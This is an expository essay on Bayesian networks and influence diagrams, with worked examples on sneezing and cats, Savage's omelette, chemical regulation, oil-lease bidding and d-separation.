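# Bayesian networks and influence diagrams as models of causes and decisions

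## Uncertain variables, states of the world and choices

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows join uncertain quantities, and each quantity has a small table of probabilities. From the diagram and the tables, one can calculate how probable any combination of facts is, and how the probabilities change when some of the facts become known. An influence diagram adds a decision maker's choices and a measure of how good each outcome would be, so one can compute the best choice. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s. Bayesian networks reached computer science and statistics in the 1980s, although Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, notes that the underlying mathematics is usually credited to Sewall Wright's papers of 1921 and 1934.

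People who build these graphs mostly draw the arrows from causes to effects, because the probabilities are easier to judge in that direction. But the arrows need not represent causes, and a graph that predicts well can still give the wrong answer about what would happen if somebody intervened to change something. The central question in the subject is how much such a graph can express about causes, and what has to be added before it can express more.

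### Variables and joint states

A random variable is anything uncertain that has exactly one value in each way the world might be. Poole and Mackworth (2010), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 6.1*, define it as a function from possible worlds to values. Tomorrow's temperature and the answer to a yes-or-no question are both random variables.

Suppose a visitor to a friend's house starts sneezing. The cause could be the start of a cold or an allergic reaction to a cat, and scratches on the furniture suggest that there may be a cat. The story comes from a 1990 study, now online as Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, in which people reasoned aloud about a man named Harry. Harry saw paw-prints instead of scratches, and later heard a dog. Shachter's simpler version has five yes-or-no variables: Cat,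 Cat allergy (an attack now, not a lasting tendency to have them), Scratched furniture, Cold and Sneezing.

A joint state gives a value to every variable at once, for instance: cat, allergic attack, scratches, no cold, sneezing. Five variables with two values each make $2^5 = 32$ joint states. A joint distribution gives each of the 32 a probability, and these sum to 1. That is enough to answer any question about probability in the model. The probability of sneezing is the sum over the 16 joint states in which the visitor sneezes. The conditional probability of a cold given sneezing is

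$$P(\text{cold} \mid \text{sneezing}) = \frac{P(\text{cold and sneezing})}{P(\text{sneezing})},$$

the share of the sneezing cases, weighted by probability, in which there is also a cold.

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$ if the same holds once the value of $Z is known, that is, if $P(x \mid y, z) = P(x \mid z)$ for every combination of values $y$ and $z$ that has positive probability. If the visitor does not know whether there is a cat, an allergic attack is evidence that the furniture has scratches, because it suggests that there is a cat. Once she knows whether there is a cat, she learns nothing more about the furniture from the attack.

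### From 31 numbers to 10

Writing down the joint distribution directly takes 31 numbers, one for each joint state except the last, which follows because the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody knows all these numbers offhand. Charniak (1991) uses another household puzzle, with a porch light and a barking dog as clues, to make the same point that probabilities for every combination of circumstances are typically unavailable. With a graph, one needs far fewer numbers.

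The graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, which has arrows between some of its nodes and no path along the arrows that leads back to its starting point. If an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is the parent and the second is its child. A node's descendants are all the nodes that can be reached from it by following arrows forward. Ruling out loops is less restrictive than it might seem, because, as Shachter points out, any joint distribution can be represented without them. For example, prices and quantities affect each other, and Shachter redraws that loop as a sequence of prices and quantities over time.

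In the sneezing network, Cat has arrows into Cat allergy and Scratched furniture, while Cold and Cat allergy each have an arrow into Sneezing. Now take the variables in an order that puts parents before children: Cat, Cold, Cat allergy, Scratched furniture, Sneezing. The chain rule of probability holds for any distribution over them:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_5) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\,P(x_3 \mid x_1,x_2)\,P(x_4 \mid x_1,x_2,x_3)\,P(x_5 \mid x_1,\dots,x_4).$$

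The first factor needs one number. The second needs two, one for each value of Cat, and the rest need 4, 8 and 16. That comes to 31 again, so the chain rule alone saves nothing. The saving comes from an assumption: given its parents, each variable is independent of the other variables that come before it in the order. One can then strike everything but the parents out of each factor:

$$P(\text{all five}) = P(\text{Cat})\,P(\text{Cold})\,P(\text{Allergy} \mid \text{Cat})\,P(\text{Scratches} \mid \text{Cat})\,P(\text{Sneezing} \mid \text{Cold}, \text{Allergy}).$$

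This product is the factorisation of the joint distribution, and it needs $1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 10$ numbers. Each reduction in the count depends on an assumption about the household. Whether the visitor has a cold is independent of whether her friend keeps a cat (2 numbers become 1), and a cold doesn't affect whether a cat sets off an attack (4 become 2). Once we know whether there is a cat, the cold and the attack tell us nothing more about the scratches (8 become 2). The cat and the scratches are relevant to the sneezing only through the attack (16 become 4).

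A DAG with one such table per variable is a Bayesian network, which Shachter and many others call a "belief network". Henrion and Druzdzel give plausible numbers for the sneezing story. The entries for scratches below are adapted from their numbers for paw-prints, with the dog left out.

| Variable | Parents | Probability of "yes" | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | none | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cold | none | 0.08 | 1 |
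| Cat allergy | Cat | 0.8 with a cat, 0 without | 2 |
| Scratched furniture | Cat | 0.55 with a cat, 0.1 without | 2 |
| Sneezing | Cold, Cat allergy | 0.99 with both, 0.9 with either alone, 0 with neither | 4 |

The probability of a joint state is the product of one entry from each row. For a cat, an attack, scratches, no cold and sneezing, that is $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.55 \times 0.92 \times 0.9 \approx 0.036$. For a cold and sneezing, with no cat, no attack and no scratches, it is about 0.058. Adding up the joint states that include sneezing gives about 0.139, and adding up those that include both sneezing and a cold gives about 0.073, so the probability of a cold given sneezing is about 0.52. The people in Henrion and Druzdzel's study used hardly any numbers, and most of them judged that the cold was about as likely as not.

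So far, the arrow from Cat to Cat allergy only shows which variables appear in which table. The arithmetic does not make it a causal claim. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, compares the arrows of a purely probabilistic DAG to the construction lines on an architect's plan, which help with the drawing but correspond to nothing in the house. In Dawid's view, the arrows can be read causally, but only with a separate set of rules connecting the graph to the world.

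### An implicit state space

The 32 joint states make up the model's state space, which is implicit because the modeler names five variables and fills in ten numbers without listing the combinations. The model can compute the probability of any joint state from those numbers when needed. This is a convenience with five variables. With 30 yes-or-no variables and at most three parents each, there are more than a billion joint states, almost all of which no one will ever consider, but the tables hold at most 240 numbers.

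The tables are also local. If the friend's cat turns out to have no claws, changing a single entry for Scratched furniture updates the probability of every affected joint state.

Henrion and Druzdzel found that subjects reasoning unaided commonly picked out one or two combinations of states that made a coherent story (Harry has a cold, there is no cat, the dog left the paw-prints) and compared those. Doing this for every combination would be exact probabilistic reasoning. Comparing only a few is a fair approximation if they include the most probable ones, but it can be badly wrong if people don't think of a likely story.

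The compression can introduce errors, because a missing arrow is an assumption that may be false. Shachter's example is a model from 1956 that companies long used for bidding on contracts. Its mathematics included the hidden assumption that, once a company knows its own bid, its rivals' bids provide no further information about the contract's value. They do provide some, because a company that outbids everyone has probably overestimated the value. The mistake came to light only in 1971, after it had cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars on leases in the Gulf of Mexico.

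The choice of variables also determines which differences the model can represent. When the people in the study learned that a small dog was barking in the next room, they raised their belief in the cold again, because the dog might account for the paw-prints. The five-variable network has no variable for the barking. Each of its joint states covers both cases with a dog and cases without one, so the model does not rule out a dog. Adding the variables Dog and Barking splits each of these states into four.

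### Savage's acts, states and consequences

The sneezing network has no decisions. The usual starting point for those is Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). Savage calls the object the person is concerned about "the world", and a state of the world is "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". An event is a set of states. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

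Savage gives the example of a cook making an omelette. The cook has already broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The consequences below closely follow Savage's wording. The utilities in brackets are invented, and measure how much this cook likes each consequence.

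| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (100) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (95) | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (80) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (82) | five-egg omelette (85) |

Heckerman and Shachter stress in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* that the consequence is a deterministic function of the act and the state, so any uncertainty about an act's consequence is uncertainty about the state. If the cook is unsure whether one bad egg spoils an omelette, Savage includes that doubt in the states as well. There are then four states, since the egg may be good or rotten and a rotten egg may or may not spoil an omelette.

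The rule of choice is to maximise expected utility. For an act $f$, with $f(s)$ the consequence of $f$ in state $s$,

$$U(f) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

where $P$ is the person's probability for each state and $u$ the utility of each consequence. With a one-in-ten chance that the egg is rotten, the bowl comes to 90, the saucer to 93.5 and throwing the egg away to 82.3, so the cook should reach for a saucer. Breaking the egg straight into the bowl is best only if the chance of rot is below 1 in 17, and throwing it out only if the chance exceeds about 72 percent.

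Savage derived probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts instead of assuming them. His book lays down conditions on these preferences, such as that they contain no cycles, and proves that anyone who meets the conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. The preferences determine a single probability function, and they determine the utilities except for the zero and the unit of the scale. Joyce (2005), in *Decision Theory*, adds that such a person need not calculate anything or even have the concept of expected utility.

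The scheme also covers sequences of choices. Instead of "break into bowl", the cook can consider "break into bowl and, in case of disaster, have toast", and so choose a whole policy at once. Savage conceded that planning an entire life this way would be "utterly ridiculous", and that even a picnic or a game of chess is too much. In practice, people isolate a small world and decide within it. If only one egg in a dozen is brown, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state of the one-egg world and covers $2^{11} = 2048$ states of the twelve-egg world. The five-variable network is likewise a small world relative to the network with the dog. Savage could offer no general criteria for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might depend on judgment and experience.

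### Joint states that an act can change

A joint state of a network resembles a state of the world in Savage's sense, since each settles every question that can be asked in the model. The difference is that a network may contain any variable, including ones that an act would change, while Savage's states must be the same whatever the person does.

Joyce shows what goes wrong otherwise with a man at a party who likes to drink and has to drive home. The man frames his choice like this:

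| Act | Car accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | −100 | 1 |
| Stay sober | −101 | 0 |

Drinking is better by 1 in each column, so if he gives an accident the same probability whichever act he considers, the expected utility of drinking is higher by 1, whatever that probability is. The advice to drink is absurd, because drinking makes an accident more likely. If the chance of an accident is, say, 10 percent when drunk and 1 percent when sober, the expected utilities are −9.1 for drinking and −1.01 for staying sober. "Accident" would be a suitable variable in a Bayesian network, but it cannot be a state of the world for this decision because its probability depends on what he chooses.

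The remedy is to choose states that the decision does not affect. For a smoker wondering whether to quit, the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Decision Theory* rejects length of life as the state, since smoking shortens life, and proposes the smoker's physiological propensity to react to smoking. Heckerman and Shachter instead define each state by what would happen under each act. With two acts, continue or quit, and two consequences, cancer or no cancer, four states are enough: cancer only if the smoker continues, cancer only if the smoker quits, cancer in both cases, and cancer in neither. In general, $a$ acts and $c$ consequences require at most $c^a$ states. No one can observe which of the four states is true, because a smoker who quits never finds out what would have happened had they continued.

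If the sneezing visitor is deciding whether to take an antihistamine, sneezing belongs to the consequence, because the pill may change whether she sneezes. A joint state of the network includes whether she sneezes, but a state of the world would instead have to include two facts: whether she would sneeze with the pill, and whether she would sneeze without it. If she were only deciding whether to bet a friend that she has a cold, and the bet affected none of the five variables, the 32 joint states would serve as Savage's states unchanged. So whether a variable can be part of the state depends on which acts are available. It can also depend on the time. Skyrms (1990) observes that in a sequence of decisions, an option may be first a consequence, then an act, then part of the state of the world.

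Savage's separation of acts from states leaves the person with no probabilities for her own acts, which the Alignment Forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts as a failure of the theory. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rival theory of 1965 treats acts as propositions with probabilities like any others and weighs each outcome by its probability given the act. The drinker can therefore keep his table and use a different accident rate in each row. Those who want states that do not depend on the act also differ on what dependence is. The Stanford entry requires states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, while Joyce requires that the agent not believe she can causally influence which state obtains. The two conditions agree for the egg and the drunk driver, but they differ when an act is evidence about a state that it does not causally influence.

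## Influence diagrams as a substitute for decision trees, 1973–1981

In the early 1970s, decision analysts usually worked with decision trees. A tree holds the same kind of information as Savage's table of acts and states, but arranges it in time order. Squares stand for decisions and circles for uncertain events, with a branch for each alternative or outcome. Each path from left to right is one sequence of choices and events, with a value at its end. In *Decision Structuring Aid*, Merkhofer, Miller and colleagues (1977) draw a tree for a naval commander who has to neutralise an airfield by air strike or blockade. The commander doesn't know whether hospital planes will be on the airfield, or whether the enemy will attack in response.

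To solve a tree, one works back from the ends. At a circle, one averages the values to its right, weighted by their probabilities. At a square, one keeps the highest value and notes the branch that leads to it. The branch kept at the first square is the best initial choice.

### Trees that grew too large

The problem with decision trees is their size. A tree with four variables, whether decisions or uncertain events, has $3^4 = 81$ paths if each variable has three possibilities. With ten variables it has 59,049. Each further variable triples the number of paths, but adds only one node and a few arrows to an influence diagram.

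Analysts at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California invented influence diagrams. In *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2006), Howard, Matheson and three of the other inventors date the first use to 1973. The analysts were modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to measure the value of the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected. The region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional decision tree. At first they saw the diagrams as a way to get smaller trees that needed fewer probabilities.

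Analysts made decision trees smaller by coalescence, which *Software Development for Decision Analysis* (Miller, 1974) describes as the removal of redundant parts. For example, if tomorrow's share price depends on the past only through today's price, all price histories that end in the same price today have the same prospects, but a tree gives each history its own branch. An analyst can merge those branches. Without merging, a process that continues indefinitely needs an infinite tree. To decide what to merge, however, the analyst must know which variables depend on which. Two variables are either dependent or independent, but Miller's group found 18 ways for three variables to be related.

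Miller's report cites an internal memorandum of October 1974 titled "Coalescence and Influence Diagrams", so the name was in use by then. Later accounts date the invention to the middle or even the late 1970s.

Others had already used arrows to show dependence. In 1921 the geneticist Sewall Wright used path diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects, to work out how much each cause contributed to a correlation. In 1961 the statistician I. J. Good tried to measure how strongly one event in a network tends to cause another. Shachter credits the SRI group with the first full description of a joint distribution factorised along a directed graph, in a 1976 report by Miller, Merkhofer, Howard, Matheson and Rice and in Howard and Matheson's later account. The group's aim was more practical than Wright's and Good's study of causes. According to Dawson (1986), in *The Influence Diagramer's Toolbox*,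 the original idea was to describe the structure of decision problems to computers, under a contract with the Pentagon's research agency.

Howard and Matheson's 1981 technical report became the standard account, although it was hard to find for years. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, recalls that readers had to track down a copy. A journal finally published the report 24 years after it first appeared, as *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005).

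Analysts kept using decision trees in the meantime. In 1977, Merkhofer and colleagues still built their aid for naval commanders around trees, and found it hard to think of a decision that a tree could not represent. In 1986, Dawson reported that analysts mainly used influence diagrams to talk to clients and experts, and translated them into trees to solve them, though by then algorithms existed that could solve the diagrams without trees.

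### The parts of the diagram

*Influence Diagrams, their Evaluation and their Applications* (Witte, Lucchese and Vinkhuijzen, 2015) retells one of Howard and Matheson's examples, in which an agency has to ban, restrict or permit the use of a chemical that may cause cancer. In a simplified version, the diagram has six nodes of four kinds.

| Kind of node | Usual shape | In this diagram | What an arrow into it means |
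|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | oval | Carcinogenicity, Exposure | the parent is relevant to the node's probabilities |
| Deterministic | double oval | Economic value, Cancer cost | the parent helps to fix the node's value |
| Decision | rectangle | Usage | the decision maker knows the parent's value when choosing |
| Utility | diamond | Net benefit | the parent matters to how good the outcome is |

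Usage has arrows into Exposure and Economic value. Exposure and Carcinogenicity have arrows into Cancer cost, and Net benefit is Economic value minus Cancer cost. The value of a deterministic node can still be uncertain. The agency would know the cancer cost exactly if it knew the exposure and whether the chemical is carcinogenic, but it may know neither.

The following numbers are invented, with money in millions of dollars. The chemical is carcinogenic with probability 0.3. Its economic value is 100 if the agency permits it, 60 if the agency restricts it and 0 if the agency bans it. Exposure is high with probability 0.8 under a permit and 0.2 under a restriction, and otherwise low. A ban prevents exposure. If the chemical is carcinogenic, the cancer cost is 200 with high exposure and 50 with low exposure. If it is harmless, the cost is 0.

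Permitting a carcinogen therefore has an expected net benefit of $100 - (0.8 \times 200 + 0.2 \times 50) = -70$, and restricting it has one of −20. Averaged over whether the chemical is a carcinogen, the expected net benefit is $0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 70 = 49$ for a permit, 36 for a restriction and 0 for a ban. An agency that knows no more than this and cares only about expected monetary value should permit the chemical.

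### What the decision maker knows, and when

No arrow enters Usage in this diagram, so the agency decides without knowing whether the chemical is carcinogenic. An arrow into a decision node is an information arc and, unlike an arrow into a chance node, has no probabilities attached. If an information arc is missing, the decision maker won't know the variable's value before deciding, whereas leaving out an arrow between two chance nodes means assuming independence.

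With an information arc from Carcinogenicity to Usage, the agency can permit a harmless chemical and ban a carcinogenic one, which raises the expected benefit to $0.7 \times 100 = 70$. The increase of 21 is the value of the information, and the most the agency should pay for any test. Witte and colleagues point out that this value is never negative, because a decision maker can always ignore what she learns.

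Real tests make mistakes, which an influence diagram can represent with a chance node, Test. An arrow runs from Carcinogenicity to Test and an information arc from Test to Usage, with no direct arc from Carcinogenicity to Usage. If the test is right 90 percent of the time for both kinds of chemical, the best policy is to ban after a positive result and permit after a negative one. The expected benefit is $0.7 \times 0.9 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 0.1 \times 70 = 60.9$, so the test is worth 11.9.

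A single decision maker has to make several decisions one after another, so the diagram must also fix their order. Dawson mentions a model of NASA's Voyager Mars project, in which the configuration of the second mission had to be chosen before anyone knew the outcome of the first. The diagram therefore has no information arc from the first outcome to the second configuration.

The no-forgetting rule covers what carries over from one decision to the next. Whatever the decision maker knew at an earlier decision, she still knows at every later one, and she also remembers what she chose. If the agency first decides whether to order the test and later decides on usage, there is an information arc from the first decision to the second whether or not anyone draws it. A textbook appendix, also called *Influence Diagrams*, lists no forgetting as one of three rules, the others being no loops and a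 single measure of value. (There can be several utility nodes, as long as their values add up to one total.)

The no-forgetting assumption is an idealisation, and it makes long problems much harder to solve. If a decision follows ten yes-or-no observations, the decision maker needs a plan for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of results.

### From diagram to tree and back

To turn a diagram into a tree, an analyst first puts its decision and chance nodes in order. Whatever the decision maker knows when making a decision goes before it, and whatever she doesn't know goes after it. Each chance node must also come after its parents, because its probabilities depend on them. The diagram without the test can be ordered this way, with Usage first, then Carcinogenicity and Exposure.

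The diagram with the test fails because Carcinogenicity would have to come both before and after Usage. Carcinogenicity is a parent of Test, so it has to come before Test, which has to come before Usage. But the agency doesn't know the carcinogenicity when it decides, so Carcinogenicity also has to come after Usage. Witte and colleagues describe the general obstacle as an unobserved variable that influences both something that comes before a decision and something that comes after it.

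The way out is Bayes' rule. A chemist can judge how often the test is positive for a carcinogen (0.9) and for a harmless chemical (0.1), while the tree needs the probabilities the other way round. A positive result has probability $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$, and

$$P(\text{carcinogenic} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.34} \approx 0.79.$$

After a negative result, the probability is about 0.05. With these numbers, one can draw the arrow from Test to Carcinogenicity instead, and the tree starts with the test result. Before influence diagrams, analysts used two trees for this: a "nature's tree", with the probabilities in the order an expert can judge them, and a decision tree, with events in the order the decision maker learns of them. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) says that a single diagram replaced the "awkward manipulations" of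 both.

The diagram has its own weaknesses. If everything depends on everything else, its tables are as large as the tree it replaces. Trees also make it easier to represent cases in which some events can't happen. If a doctor orders no blood test, that branch of the tree has no test result, but a diagram always includes a node for the result. Witte and colleagues give this node an extra value for "no result".

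### Relevance instead of cause

The reversed diagram represents the same joint distribution as the original and leads to the same policy. An arrow into a chance node means that someone judged the child's probabilities given the parent's value. It can't in general mean that the parent causes the child, because a laboratory result doesn't make a chemical carcinogenic. Dawson supports this by noting that one can expand the joint distribution of $n$ variables into a product of conditional distributions in $n!$ correct ways, one for each order of the variables. Five variables have 120 orders. Some orders need fewer arrows than others, and reversing one arrow may mean adding more, but neither fact makes any one order causal.

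The word "influence" suggests a one-way effect, which may be why Howard later preferred to speak of "relevance". Relevance runs in both directions, so if we can learn something about the chemical from the test result, we can also learn something about the result from the chemical.

The arrow from Usage to Exposure is harder to read this way. The agency has no probability for its own decision, so Bayes' rule can't reverse the arrow. The table for Exposure gives one probability of high exposure if the agency permits the chemical and another if it restricts it, which looks very much like a claim about the effect of an action.

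The SRI group ran into a related problem as early as 1974, when it tried to value information about something that the decision affects. If the agency were to know the exposure before deciding on usage, the diagram would need an information arc from Exposure to Usage. That arc would close a loop, because Usage already has an arrow into Exposure. Miller reports that the group concluded that an uncertain quantity has to become more than one random variable if its probabilities depend on a decision. Here the variables would be the exposure under a permit and the exposure under a restriction. The agency could in principle learn both before it chose. Both can belong to a state of the world in Savage's sense, as in the case of the sneezing visitor and her pill.

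### Bidding for oil

In the contract-bidding case, the costly mistake was about which quantities are relevant to each other. Shachter compares the two models by representing each as a graph with three nodes: the contract's value, the company's own bid and its rivals' bids. In Friedman's 1956 model, arrows run from the company's own bid to the value and to the rivals' bids, but no arrow connects the value and the rivals' bids. These two are therefore independent for a company that knows its own bid. In the 1971 model by three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, arrows run from the value to each of the bids, and no arrow connects the bids. The bids are therefore irrelevant to each other once the value is known, assuming that nobody colludes.

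Now suppose the company bids $b$ and wins. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the contract has value $v$ is

$$P(v \mid b, \text{win}) = P(v \mid b) \times \frac{P(\text{win} \mid b, v)}{P(\text{win} \mid b)}.$$

In Friedman's graph, the chance of winning with a given bid does not depend on $v$, so the fraction equals 1 and winning gives the bidder no information about $v$. In the corrected graph, a given bid wins less often when $v$ is high, because rivals tend to bid more for a rich tract. The fraction is then above 1 for low values of $v$ and below 1 for high ones, so winning shifts probability towards the low values, an effect known as the winner's curse.

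In an invented example, an oil tract is worth \$100 million or \$50 million with equal probability. Four companies each survey it. Given the tract's value, the surveys are independent, and each is right with probability 0.7. A company bids \$80 million after a good survey and much less after a bad one, and a random draw settles ties.

A company with a good survey puts the probability that the tract is rich at 0.7 and the tract's expected value at \$85 million, so it appears to gain \$5 million by winning. But it wins with probability 0.35 if the tract is rich and 0.63 if it is poor. Winning therefore lowers the probability of a rich tract to 0.57 and the expected value to \$78.3 million, and the company loses an average of \$1.7 million on each tract it wins. With nine rivals instead of three, the expected value of a tract it wins falls to \$75.4 million.

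The surveys in this example are unbiased, but the auction selects for overestimates. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes the engineers' observation that "any company tends to win tracts (or prizes) which it has overvalued" and proves the effect in a more general model. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, point out that the winner loses money when the overestimate exceeds the gap between estimate and bid. Here the overestimate is \$6.7 million and the gap is \$5 million, so the winner loses money despite bidding below its estimate. The usual advice, which EconPort gives, is to assume that one's own estimate is the highest and discount it before bidding.

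The argument holds only if the contract is worth about the same to everyone. Thaler (1988) suggests testing it by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins, and the winning bid will probably be above their value.

Friedman's mistake was to omit the arrow between the value and the rivals' bids. The direction of the arrows was not the problem. In the corrected graph, Bayes' rule can reverse the arrow between the value and the company's own bid, which gives a chain from the company's bid to the value to the rivals' bids. This chain represents the same distributions and leads to the same curse.

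All these graphs treat the company's own bid as a chance variable, as an outsider would. For the company, the bid is a decision, with an information arc from its own survey. Whether it wins is a deterministic node with both sides' bids as parents, and the company's utility depends on the tract's value, its bid and whether it wins. An outsider who sees the company make a high bid should think the tract more valuable, because the bid is evidence of a good survey. The company already knows the survey result, and raising its bid doesn't change how much oil is in the ground.

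## Bayesian networks and the reading of independence from a graph, 1982–1990

Each of the bidding graphs has only three nodes, so it is easy to see which quantities are irrelevant to each other. Larger graphs are harder to read. Howard and Matheson's 1981 report had one general rule: given its parents, a variable is independent of all other variables except its descendants. The sneezing visitor can't use this rule directly to work out whether, given her sneeze, scratches on the furniture are relevant to whether she has a cold. During the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, found an exact rule for answering such questions, along with fast ways to compute probabilities from some kinds of graph.

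Interest in Bayesian networks came from expert systems, programs that give advice on a narrow problem such as a medical diagnosis. Most people who built these programs had given up on probability. Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993) recall in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* that this was because probability seemed to require enormous joint distributions, and nobody knew how to compute from these quickly. Builders used substitutes such as fuzzy logic. Pearl, in *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), called it a "myth" that a respectable model of inexact reasoning has to break some of the laws of probability. In *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, Pearl (1986) added that people hesitate to put a number on a conditional probability but can easily say whether two things are related. An expert can therefore draw the graph first and supply the numbers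 later.

### Chains, forks and common effects

Suppose one arrow joins $A$ and $B$, another joins $B$ and $C$, and no arrow joins $A$ and $C$. The two arrows can meet at $B$ in three ways.

| Pattern | In the sneezing network | $A$ and $C$ if $B$ is unknown | $A$ and $C$ if $B$ is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, $A \to B \to C$ | Cat → Cat allergy → Sneezing | may be dependent | independent |
| Fork, $A \leftarrow B \to C$ | Cat allergy ← Cat → Scratched furniture | may be dependent | independent |
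| Common effect, $A \to B \leftarrow C$ | Cold → Sneezing ← Cat allergy | independent | may be dependent |

In a chain or a fork, knowing the middle variable makes the outer two irrelevant to each other. When two variables have a common effect, knowing the effect can make them dependent. A visitor's cold and allergic attack are unrelated, for example, but once we know the visitor has sneezed, ruling out one makes the other more likely. Evidence about a descendant of the common effect can also make the causes dependent, so a friend who hears something like a sneeze from the next room can draw the same inference.

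Pearl combined these patterns into a rule for whole graphs, called d-separation (the "d" stands for "directional"). A path is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point. A set of variables $Z$ blocks a path if the path contains either

- the middle node of a chain or fork, and that node is in $Z$, or
- a common effect, and neither it nor any of its descendants is in $Z$.

If $Z$ blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$, then $Z$ d-separates them, and they are independent given $Z$.

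Only one path connects the cold with the scratches: Cold → Sneezing ← Cat allergy ← Cat → Scratched furniture. Sneezing, a common effect of the cold and the allergy, blocks this path until it is observed. If the visitor then learns whether there is a cat, or whether she is having an allergy attack, the path closes again.

### How scratches make a cold less likely

The numbers here are simpler than those in the earlier table, to keep the arithmetic easy. The visitor has a cold with probability 0.1, and there is a cat with probability 0.2. She has an attack with probability 0.5 if there is a cat and 0 otherwise. The furniture is scratched with probability 0.8 if there is a cat and 0.1 otherwise. The visitor sneezes exactly when she has a cold or an attack.

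The probability of an attack is then $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, and the probability of sneezing is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.19$. Everyone with a cold sneezes, so

$$P(\text{cold} \mid \text{sneezing}) = \frac{0.1}{0.19} \approx 0.53.$$

Now she notices the scratches. They raise the probability of a cat from 0.2 to $0.16/(0.16 + 0.08) = 2/3$, and so, leaving the sneeze aside for a moment, they raise the probability of an attack to 1/3. Given the scratches, sneezing has probability $1 - 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.4$, and

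$$P(\text{cold} \mid \text{sneezing, scratches}) = \frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.25.$$

If a test then confirms the allergic attack, the probability of a cold falls back to its original 0.10. If the test rules out an attack, the cold is certain.

Geiger and Pearl, in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, illustrate this pattern with rain and a broken pipe, either of which can wet a pavement. Once we know that the pavement is wet, believing more strongly in one cause makes us believe less in the other, because the first would "explain away" the observation. The scratches change what the visitor should believe about her cold, without affecting her health, because they are evidence for a rival explanation.

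The probability of a cold returns to exactly 0.10 because an attack makes sneezing certain in this example, so the sneeze is no longer evidence of a cold once the visitor knows about the attack. In the earlier table, an attack alone causes sneezing with probability 0.9, and the probability of a cold would end at 0.087, slightly above its starting value of 0.08. Whatever the numbers, d-separation guarantees that once the visitor knows about the sneeze and the attack, the scratches do not change the probability of a cold.

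### The moral graph

Checking every path by eye is laborious and invites mistakes. Lauritzen and three colleagues published an equivalent test in 1990 that Spiegelhalter and colleagues consider simpler. To find out whether $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$, one proceeds as follows, in Dawid's version:

1. Keep only the variables in the question and their ancestors, meaning all the nodes from which one can reach them by following arrows forward. Delete the rest.
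2. Wherever two nodes have a child in common and no arrow between them, join them with a line. Then turn all the arrows into plain lines. Since this "marries" the unmarried parents, the result is called the moral graph.
3. Look for a route from $X$ to $Y$ that avoids $Z$. If there isn't one, $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$.

When nothing is observed, the first step of the test for Cold and Scratched furniture leaves only Cold, Cat and Scratched furniture. No line reaches Cold, so the two are independent. If the visitor has sneezed, all five variables stay, and the second step adds a line between Cold and Cat allergy. The route Cold – Cat allergy – Cat – Scratched furniture avoids Sneezing, so the test finds no independence. If $Z$ contains both Sneezing and Cat allergy, no route avoids $Z$, so Cold and Scratched furniture are independent given $Z$.

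Nodes have to be deleted before parents are married, because marrying the parents of Sneezing first would connect Cold with Cat allergy even when Sneezing had not been observed.

A computer can check d-separation without listing the paths, which can be very numerous. Geiger, Verma and Pearl, in *d-Separation*, give an algorithm that spreads outwards from $X$ and never takes a forbidden pair of steps, such as passing through a common effect for which there is no evidence. Its running time is at most proportional to the number of arrows. The same algorithm identifies the tables that a calculation needs. Each table gets a dummy node with an arrow into the table's variable. If the dummy is d-separated from the variable of interest given the evidence, the table can't affect the answer. For example, computing the probability of a cold given a sneeze doesn't require the table for how often cats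 scratch furniture.

### Soundness and completeness

Papers from 1988 and 1989 established how far one can trust d-separation. In *Causal Networks*, Verma and Pearl proved that the rule is sound: if $Z$ d-separates $X$ and $Y$ in a DAG, then $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ in every distribution that factorises along that DAG.

The proof starts from the assumptions behind the factorisation, one for each variable. It then adds the variables one at a time and uses only four properties of irrelevance, each of which may hold given some background knowledge $Z$:

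- Symmetry: if $Y$ is irrelevant to $X$, then $X$ is irrelevant to $Y$.
- Decomposition: if $Y$ and $W$ together are irrelevant to $X$, then so is $Y$ alone.
- Weak union: if $Y$ and $W$ together are irrelevant to $X$, then $W$ is still irrelevant after one learns $Y$.
- Contraction: if $Y$ is irrelevant to $X$, and $W$ is irrelevant to $X$ after one learns $Y$, then $Y$ and $W$ together are irrelevant to $X$.

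The four properties do not involve probability, so d-separation is also sound for other relations that have them, such as certain dependencies between the columns of a database.

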